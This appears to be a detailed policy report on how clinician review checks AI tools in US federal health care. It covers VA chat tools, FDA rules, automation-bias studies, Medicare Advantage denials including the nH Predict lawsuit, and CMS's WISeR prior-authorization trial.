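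The inspectors found an internal app where staff had shared 135 prompts, instructions users give a chat tool. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for drafting clinical notes and 17 for summaries. Most of these clinical prompts served much the same purpose as Ambient AI Scribe. VA had labelled the scribe high-impact but not the chat tools, so it applied OMB's minimum practices only to the scribe.

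VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. VA OIG called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes something new, such as a medical record entry. One leader described the policy as to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice means a clinician reading a draft between appointments.

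VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If that rate applies per sentence, a clinician who handles twenty 20-sentence notes a day would have to catch about six invented sentences, two or three of them serious. Newer models may invent less. The software also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

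VA could not tell how often such errors reached patients. Its safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and inspectors who searched it for mentions of AI found none. The search could have missed AI-related errors, because VA had no way to identify which records AI had helped write and the reporting form had no AI category. The National Center for Patient Safety, the VA office responsible for learning from such reports, had asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a decision.

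The under secretary for health agreed to two of VA OIG's three recommendations and in principle to the third. VA plans to define which clinical uses of chat tools are permitted and to require testing, training and monitoring, with penalties for misuse. The target date is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact AI.

VA OIG's own staff used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. They checked the output against the originals and concluded that their use wasn't high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for any decision. VA's leaders could make a similar argument about a doctor who checks a draft note. The argument would be good if the doctor reliably checked, but VA had no way of knowing whether that happened.

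### When a clinician's review takes the place of regulation

A VA spokesperson told Nextgov, in *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025), that a large proportion of the department's AI uses are devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

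- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

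The first condition excludes AI for colonoscopies and mammograms from the exemption, so this software remains a device however carefully the doctor checks it. The exemption matters more for software that works from records, such as VA's STORM, which the Department of Veterans Affairs (2024) described to Congress as a tool for identifying patients at risk from opioids. The fourth condition could determine whether a system like STORM is exempt.

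The latest version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains what an independent review needs. FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language the intended patients, the required data, how it developed and tested the algorithm, and the results of clinical studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data for the particular patient. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition for independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for one. FDA gives automation bias as the reason and notes that it gets worse under time pressure. For example, FDA would not enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

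FDA generally treats software that gives one specific answer, instead of options, as a device. Under the 2026 guidance, it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic. Making a company add bad options to a list would be silly, but a clinician who sees a single answer has less to compare it with.

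Lawyers disagree about how much FDA's updates changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA did not ask for public comment.

The test's main weakness is that it depends on what the maker intends and explains. FDA says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it doesn't generally ask for evidence that clinicians review the recommendations in practice. A company could write an excellent explanation that nobody reads. OPM's reading of "principal basis" has a similar problem, because the promise of an independent review removes other safeguards there too. General-purpose chat tools probably escape FDA's rules even more easily, because a product's status depends on its intended use and their makers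 sell them for office work. A VA doctor who uses one to summarise a patient's history may be the only check on the tool.

HHS may also reduce the information available for such reviews. In December 2025 it proposed dropping a requirement for "model cards", which describe the AI in certified health record software. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* gave August 2026 as the expected date for the final rule and advised hospitals to consider strengthening their own AI governance.

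### The nondiscrimination rule

*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), a separate federal rule at 45 CFR 92.210, requires healthcare organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify clinical tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in HHS's Federal Register notice (2026), and HHS confirmed that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

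Unlike OMB's memo, the rule also covers non-automated tools, such as a scoring formula on paper. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the rule applies to anything used to support clinical decisions, but not to scheduling or automated medical coding. It covers health programmes that HHS funds or runs, which include most private hospitals and the Indian Health Service. VA's hospitals appear to fall outside the rule because they belong to another department.

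Enforcement is harder to predict. In July 2026 HHS stopped treating unequal effects alone as a violation of Title VI, the civil rights law on race, color and national origin in federally funded programmes. The announcement doesn't mention section 92.210, which is based on the Affordable Care Act. But when a diagnostic tool works badly for one group, the harm is usually unintended, and HHS now seems less likely to pursue such cases.

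### Finding more adenomas and cancers

The best evidence on federal clinicians working with AI comes from VA's own study of colonoscopy, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026). The study compared 42 randomly selected VA facilities that received the devices with 97 that did not, across about 334,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

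Dominitz had expected weaker endoscopists to benefit most, but told GI & Hepatology News that even those who started with adenoma detection rates above 65% improved (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). VA used the results to justify buying devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

The study also contains indirect evidence that doctors reject some of the software's mistakes. Half of the 124 endoscopists surveyed thought the software gave too many false alerts. Yet after adjustment, doctors with the devices removed harmless tissue about as often as those without, which suggests they dismissed many of the false alerts. The study couldn't test whether doctors found polyps that the software had missed. A quarter of those surveyed worried about relying on the software too much.

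It is less certain that finding more adenomas prevents cancer. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled seven randomized trials with 9,639 patients and found a 12% relative increase in the detection rate. But the three trials that reported advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, showed no significant difference. Dominitz points to other research in which AI did find more advanced polyps. A large analysis of US health records, reported in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), found that cancers appeared between colonoscopies at nearly half the rate seen under earlier practice. Other improvements over the same period may explain some of the difference.

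In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published a large Swedish trial of AI in mammography in *The Lancet*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

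The trial is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole. Mammograms that the software scored as low-risk usually had one human reader instead of two, and the better overall result supports that reduction. But the trial doesn't show that the one radiologist was good at catching cancers the software missed.

### The cases the software gets wrong

Software can improve a radiologist's overall accuracy while making the radiologist less likely to catch the software's mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 100 mammograms with cancer, the software flags 90 and misses 10. A radiologist working alone finds 75 of the 100 cancers, including six of the 10 that the software missed. With the software's help, the same radiologist finds 86 of the 90 flagged cancers and two of the 10 others. The total rises from 75 to 88, but the number of the software's misses that the radiologist catches falls by two-thirds.

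To measure that ability, researchers have to give clinicians wrong suggestions on purpose. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

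In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, with and without AI results. Without AI, they missed about 3% of the abnormal cases that the supposed AI would later call normal. When they saw the wrong result and believed it would stay in the patient's file, they missed 33%. They missed 21% when the software also outlined suspicious areas on the images it flagged, so the design of the display seems to matter.

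These experiments were small. Bernstein's figures on missed cases rest on only four X-rays, and a commercial product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would not stay in use for long. Radiologists may also be more careful with real patients. But in practice they might see hundreds of correct results before a wrong one, which could make them less watchful. I would not use either study to estimate a hospital's error rate, but both make it unsafe to assume that a qualified clinician will notice when the software is wrong.

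### Working without the box

Relying on AI could also weaken the skill a clinician needs to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

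This was an observational study, so other things may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the device was off. Lost skill and reduced attention would both be bad for oversight, but retraining would remedy only lost skill. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on skill at VA remains undetermined. Dominitz compares it to the question of whether drivers with blind-spot indicators become more accident-prone without them, and asks whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps.

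Every VA facility now has AI, so VA's doctors will seldom work without it, and a modest loss of unaided skill might do patients little harm on most days. It would matter when a device broke down or when the software missed a polyp and the doctor had to find it alone. VA already tracks the use of AI and each endoscopist's detection rate, so it could schedule some colonoscopies with the device off and compare the results with the same doctors' earlier rates. VA's own results suggest that patients examined with the device off would be slightly less likely to have an adenoma found.

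## What human review is required before a Medicare or Medicaid plan refuses care?

At a VA hospital, the clinician who checks the software is usually also treating the patient. In Medicare Advantage, the reviewer works for a private insurer or its contractor and may never meet the patient. OMB's memo generally doesn't cover these insurers, but Medicare's own rules do, and they are stricter in that they require a qualified person to review the case before the plan can refuse care as medically unnecessary.

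### Who must review a Medicare Advantage refusal

A federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.566, sets the requirement. In the January 2025 copy published by FindLaw, the reviewer must be "a physician or other appropriate health care professional" with a current licence, sufficient medical expertise and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. A change CMS adopted in 2023 appears to go further by requiring the reviewer's field to match the service in question. Neither version requires a doctor, so a nurse or physiotherapist could qualify for some decisions.

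In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a gate, but only for refusals based on medical necessity. Software can approve a request without human review, which makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave the patient without treatment. If a plan refuses to pay because the hospital is outside its network, this paragraph doesn't require a clinician to review the decision.

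A second regulation, 42 CFR 422.101, requires the plan to base its decision on several things, including Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes (*Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, July 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). The plan can write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence.

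Under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, each insurer must also employ a medical director who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of every medical-necessity decision. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023, so the director of a large plan is responsible for many cases he or she will never read. These rules don't set a minimum time per case or a maximum workload, and a reviewer may see the software's recommendation before opening the patient's notes.

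### Medicaid's broader wording

Most states pay private plans to run at least part of Medicaid. Under 42 CFR 438.210 (eCFR, *Coverage and authorization of services*), the state's contract with the plan must require an individual with "appropriate expertise" in the patient's needs to make any decision to refuse or reduce a service. This requirement doesn't mention a licence, but it does require the person to make the decision, while the Medicare Advantage rule requires only that a clinician review it. A plan that has a nurse sign decisions made by software would therefore find it harder to defend itself under the Medicaid wording.

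Medicaid's rule also bars plans from paying reviewers in a way that rewards them for denying, limiting or stopping medically necessary care. For long-term services, such as help at home for a disabled person, the plan must base its decision on a current assessment of the person's needs.

For contract periods starting in 2026 or later, plans normally have 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven days to answer a standard one, down from 14. Faster answers help patients, but a plan that doesn't hire more reviewers could meet the new limit by giving each case less attention.

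### What CMS has said about algorithms

In February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* that they may use algorithms and AI to help make coverage decisions, but remain responsible for following the rules. Software that bases decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations or notes does not comply. Plans also cannot use AI to change their published coverage criteria over time.

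CMS's main example is nursing home care. Software may predict how long a patient will stay, but the plan can't end coverage on "that prediction alone". The word "alone" could have created the same loophole as "solely" in European data protection law. CMS mostly closed it by adding that the patient must no longer need that level of care when coverage ends, and that the plan can establish this only by reassessing the patient before it sends the notice.

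CMS has added little for these plans since then. In November 2024 it proposed requiring Medicare Advantage plans to provide equitable access to services whether a person or an automated system was involved. It left this out of the April 2025 final rule but said it might return to the subject. The proposal was mainly about discrimination, so dropping it did not weaken the duty to have a clinician review refusals. In June 2025 large insurers pledged to HHS that medical professionals would keep reviewing all refusals made on clinical grounds, which the law already required for Medicare Advantage. As of July 2026, the regulation's paragraphs on medical necessity still didn't mention algorithms or AI. CMS had meanwhile begun WISeR, a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare.

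The 2024 memo therefore appears to remain CMS's most specific statement on the subject. It is guidance on how CMS reads the regulation, and it doesn't specify who must do the reassessment or whether that person must see the patient.

### Day 14 in the nursing home

Walter Hayes, a hypothetical patient, is 84 and enrolled in a Medicare Advantage plan. He breaks a hip, has surgery and moves to a nursing home for rehabilitation. The plan's software compares him with past patients and predicts a stay of 14 days. On day 14, he can walk only a few steps with a frame and one person helping, and his doctor wants him to stay.

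Walter's slow progress doesn't mean the software malfunctioned. If 14 days is the median for patients like him, half of them will need longer, and a plan that stopped paying on the predicted day would cut them off even if the software were perfectly accurate. Some past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, in which case the software's predictions partly reflect insurers' decisions rather than how long patients needed care.

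Plans normally have to give at least two days' notice before coverage ends, so the reviewer needs a fresh assessment by about day 12. The reviewer mainly has to decide whether Walter still needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, only an inpatient facility can provide. To decide this, the reviewer should read that week's therapy and nursing notes, Walter's history and his doctor's reasons, and find out whether he could safely have the same therapy at home.

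If Walter now needs only help with washing and dressing, Medicare's nursing home benefit doesn't cover his stay, even though he hasn't recovered, and the reviewer could properly agree with the software. But the reviewer can't refuse coverage just because Walter's progress has stalled. Under 42 CFR 409.32, a patient's potential to recover is not the deciding factor, since someone may need skilled care to avoid getting worse.

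Review would be nominal if the reviewer saw only the predicted date and a two-line summary, or read last week's notes because this week's hadn't arrived. The same would be true if the reviewer read everything carefully but needed a manager's permission to extend coverage past day 14. An auditor could check by comparing the dates coverage ended with the dates the software predicted. If they nearly always matched, even for patients whose notes showed setbacks, the reviewers probably weren't deciding much.

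If Walter uses the fast-track appeal, the plan must prove that ending coverage was correct. It must also give a specific and detailed explanation, which it will struggle to write if nobody reassessed him.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken's family says something similar happened to him. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer, covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* by Wendell Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices.

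Lokken's estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer. They allege that the company used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, since renamed, built the program. According to Potter, it compares each patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

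Potter, citing reporting by the health news site STAT, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's projected days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a 14-day stay, 1% is a little over three hours. The target presumably applied to averages across many patients, so an employee could still have extended one patient's stay, but would have had to offset a long extension with shorter stays for others. If the report is accurate, the risk of discipline gave employees a personal reason to follow the software's projections.

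The more famous allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is much weaker. The complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that were overturned, but also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 20 cases are weak evidence about the other 9,980, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

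UnitedHealth has said since 2023 that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says it bases coverage on CMS's criteria and the plan's terms. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company denied liability and nearly all of the allegations, but admitted that Lokken's plan did not cover the services he received after the denial.

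No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair competition. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a law firm's account, explains that these claims would have required the court to rule on matters that federal Medicare law already regulates. According to Midpage's summary of *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the surviving claims concern only breaches of the plan's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out its terms.

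That document promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The case may therefore depend on what it means for a person to decide. If the evidence showed that physicians signed the refusals but the software effectively made the decisions, the court would have to say whether nominal review fulfills the promise. Unlike Dana under OMB's memo, Lokken's family also has a contract they can try to enforce.

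In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that members didn't get the claims-review service they were promised and had paid for, and would not have paid as much if they had known about nH Predict. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop customers from challenging prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

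The court has given the patients considerable access to internal documents. In September 2025 it refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. In March 2026 it granted, at least in part, six of their seven categories of requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The evidence could eventually show how reviewers used the tool, but the orders are not findings of wrongdoing by UnitedHealth.

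A trial is still far off. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of others, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. On 1 September, Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer, extended the patients' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, and required both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

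### What the Senate found

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, based on documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* cites its main finding, that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay, such as Walter's rehabilitation) more than doubled. The insurer refused 10.9% of prior authorization requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS each refused these requests about three times as often as prior authorization requests in general, and Humana more than 16 times as often.

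UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review process over the same period. The timing suggests a link, but the figures don't prove that software caused the increase, because the mix of patients or the insurer's policies may also have changed. The figures are for requests for permission to start care, while the Lokken case is mainly about stopping it. UnitedHealthcare replied that the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored CMS criteria that call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

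The Senate staff recommended that CMS collect denial figures for each type of service and make sure that predictive tools don't have undue influence on human reviewers. Medicaid's new public reports wouldn't meet the first recommendation, because the refusal rates that plans must publish combine all items and services. Routine approvals for scans could hide a sharp rise in nursing home refusals.

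### 1.2 seconds a case

The clearest evidence of health insurance review in name only comes from Cigna's private plans. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, which flagged claims where the test or treatment didn't match Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients have sued Cigna, and Potter notes that their complaint alleges a similar rate of about one denial a second.

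At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Dana's reviewer, with 14 minutes per file, would have needed 70,000 hours. Nobody can even open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so the average shows that the doctors weren't reviewing individual cases. It doesn't show that the refusals were wrong, because a simple rule about mismatched codes might be right most of the time.

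Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments. It said that the system doesn't deny anyone treatment, because the check happens after patients have received care, and that it sorts codes without using AI. The timing does make the stakes lower than in Walter's case, although a patient could still receive the bill. Whether the software uses AI matters less, since a doctor who signs fifty refusals at once isn't reviewing any of them.

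Medicare Advantage's rules would not allow a plan to refuse care as medically unnecessary after a review lasting seconds, because nobody could consider a patient's history, doctor's recommendations and notes in that time. Regulators might not notice such a short review, though. Medicaid plans must publish the average and median time they take to decide, but they count from the day the request arrives. If a request waited six days and a reviewer then spent two seconds on it, the plan would report a decision time of six days.

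## What has clinician review done in Medicare's WISeR trial?

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to ask permission before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, CMS began testing a different approach, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies, one per state, use AI to check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's existing coverage criteria. The software can approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review it before the company issues a refusal, which Medicare calls a non-affirmation.

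Records from the first three months show long waits and thousands of refusals. There seems to be no public data on how often clinicians overrode the software, so it is still unclear whether they catch its mistakes.

### Why CMS wanted the trial

The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and, in some of the trial's states, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. In its invitation to companies, *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS said it picked treatments that already had public coverage criteria and tried to leave out any where a delay could endanger the patient.

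CMS argues that WISeR could protect patients from injury in unnecessary operations and save money. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. CMS had already tried prior authorization on a small scale, which contributed to a fall in half-yearly spending on five types of outpatient procedure, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. An evaluation of prior authorization for routine ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

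There was less evidence for adding AI, and CMS called it "nascent". One of CMS's examples was a Massachusetts insurer whose software could process 88% of hip and knee requests in real time, but that figure is little evidence that the answers were right.

### One request for an injection

Irene Novak, a hypothetical 72-year-old in Arizona, has back pain, and her doctor wants to give her a steroid injection. The doctor can ask for approval first, or treat her and let the company review the bill, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025, last updated in May 2026).

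If the doctor asks for approval first, the request goes to the company directly or through the Medicare Administrative Contractor (MAC), which normally processes Medicare claims in the region. The company checks basic details such as Irene's Medicare number. If the number is missing, it dismisses the request without medical review, and the doctor has to start again. Otherwise the software compares her records with the coverage criteria. If they match, the company can approve the injection without a clinician, and the approval lasts 120 days. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger her.

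Suppose Irene's notes don't mention the treatments she has already tried, and the software finds that her request doesn't meet the criteria. A clinician must review the request and confirm that finding. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, as in Medicare Advantage. A careful clinician might find six months of physiotherapy mentioned in an old referral letter and approve the injection, but one who read only the software's summary would probably refuse it.

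After a refusal, Irene's doctor can resubmit the request with new documents as often as needed. The doctor can also ask for a "peer-to-peer" review, a conversation with a company clinician who has expertise in her condition. The company must decide within 24 hours of that conversation.

The doctor can't appeal the refusal itself. The doctor must first warn Irene in writing that Medicare probably won't pay, then give her the injection, bill for it and wait for the MAC to deny the claim. Only that denial can be appealed. Someone might risk having to pay for an injection, but few patients could take that risk for an implanted nerve stimulator. The MAC handles the appeal, so Irene would at least get a decision from outside the company that refused her.

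If the doctor treats Irene first, the MAC holds the claim while the company asks for her records. The clinic has 45 days to send them, and the company then has three days to decide. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician reviews every such claim, including those the company approves. Irene gets her injection without waiting, but the clinic may not be paid for it.

### The clinicians' qualifications and training

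CMS requires "human clinicians with relevant clinical expertise" for the treatment under review, and specifies in its payment document that they must be "appropriately licensed". It gives the example of a board-certified orthopaedic surgeon reviewing a resubmitted request for knee surgery, but doesn't require a specialist for every first refusal. CMS tells doctors in a fact sheet that the clinicians work for the companies.

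CMS specifies no training for these clinicians in the invitation, the guide or the payment document, but it requires training for the doctors who submit requests, including at least one webinar before the launch. The documents also set no minimum time per case or maximum workload, and they don't require clinicians to read the patient's notes before seeing the software's result. CMS asked applicants how they would manage the "potential adverse effects of automation and AI", which left each company to decide whether those effects included automation bias.

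Any stricter terms would have to be in the companies' participation agreements, which define "WISeR Clinician" and take precedence over the guide. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about the trial and has published the agreements.

CMS says it will regularly audit whether decisions match Medicare's criteria. Such audits could find wrongful refusals, whatever their cause. CMS said it might collect figures such as the numbers of approvals, refusals and reversals, and the time taken to decide. Its examples don't include how often clinicians overrule the software. Without that figure, an auditor who found that a company's decisions were accurate couldn't tell whether its clinicians were correcting the software's mistakes or agreeing with software that was already accurate.

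### What a refusal is worth

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. CMS takes the average Medicare payment for the treatment and related services in that area and reduces it by the percentage of claims that MACs already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company gets 25% of the remainder. CMS then adjusts the payment for quality. A company scoring at least 85% keeps all of it, one scoring 60–84% keeps 95%, and one scoring lower keeps 90%.

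If the average payment for Irene's injection is $1,000 and the MACs already denied 3% of such claims, a refusal that stands earns the company $242.50 with a good quality score or $218.25 with the worst, while an approval earns nothing.

Suppose the company receives 10,000 such requests, and 1,000 of them fail Medicare's criteria. If it refuses exactly those and has a good score, it earns $242,500. A careless company refuses the same 1,000 and another 1,000 that it should have approved. Doctors get 600 of the wrongful refusals reversed, which leaves 1,400 refusals in total. Even with the worst score, the careless company earns $305,550, or 26% more. At that score, 112 unreversed wrongful refusals would be enough for it to earn more than the first company.

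CMS replies in *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that a company loses its payment if a claim succeeds on appeal, and that a company with many inaccurate decisions may be removed from the trial. The threat of removal is probably a much stronger deterrent than a 10% cut, if CMS's audits find the errors.

CMS also argues that companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they pay for every review and get at most one payment however often a doctor resubmits. If a clinician costs $180 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each review, Irene's first refusal costs the company $60. Three more reviews would bring the cost to $240, almost the whole payment. Doctors who keep resubmitting can therefore make wrongful refusals unprofitable, but the company still profits when doctors give up. It also saves $54 if the clinician spends two minutes on a review instead of 20.

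CMS pays MACs differently, based on what their reviews cost, according to a GAO decision reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026). A MAC therefore doesn't earn more by refusing more claims.

### The first three months

EFF released about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026 and more than 800 in October. Cohen (2026) described the first batch for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Companies missed the 72-hour deadline for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix, which handles Washington, refused more than it approved.

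*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduced the second batch, which included letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson reported the letters' contents in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Company | CMS's complaint in 2026 | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 6 February: 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
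| Zyter (Arizona) | 27 February: the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said they did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix (Washington) | 17 March: some letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | 20 February: its online portal had missed an extended deadline | None in the release |

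Most of these failures happened in the steps around the clinician's review. If Zyter's account is right, a clinician could have approved a request on the second day while the patient waited weeks to hear. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

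The complaint about Virtix is more relevant to the clinicians' judgment. Refusing more than half of requests might be correct if most failed the criteria, or if doctors unfamiliar with the process omitted documents. It could also mean that clinicians were confirming bad recommendations. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations, and Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care.

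It isn't entirely clear which company had to submit a corrective action plan. EFF named Virtix in September, but Hanson quotes from a February notice in which CMS demanded a plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments. CMS may have demanded plans from both. The February notice was about Innovaccer's portal, so it isn't evidence that CMS had found bad clinical decisions at the company.

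About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request until the software was ready, and told CMS that "auto-affirming is the only path available" because the start date wouldn't move. The clinician rule allows this because it applies only to refusals. The plan would have protected patients from untested software at the company's own expense, but also removed any check on unnecessary treatment.

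Approving every request didn't necessarily get patients treated, either. In March, one provider in Ohio complained of waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that accompanies a decision. Others described patients crying in pain while they waited. These comments come from a feedback form, so they don't establish how common such delays were.

CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had been driving two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. His clinic then asked him to make a third trip to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

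### Why approvals rose in Texas

The most favourable figures come from Texas, where Cohere Health runs the reviews. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reported that about 62% of requests to Cohere were approved on first submission, "rising to 84% after physician review". Of every 38 requests not approved at first, about 22 (58%) were approved later, which looks like evidence that clinicians correct the software.

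But the figures have two possible explanations. If the software approved 62% of requests by itself, Cohere's physicians then approved more than half of the rest, and the clinician rule did a great deal of good. If the company approved 62% in its first decision, a clinician should already have reviewed the other 38% and agreed to refuse them. The later approvals would then have come from resubmissions, in which doctors supplied missing documents or argued their case.

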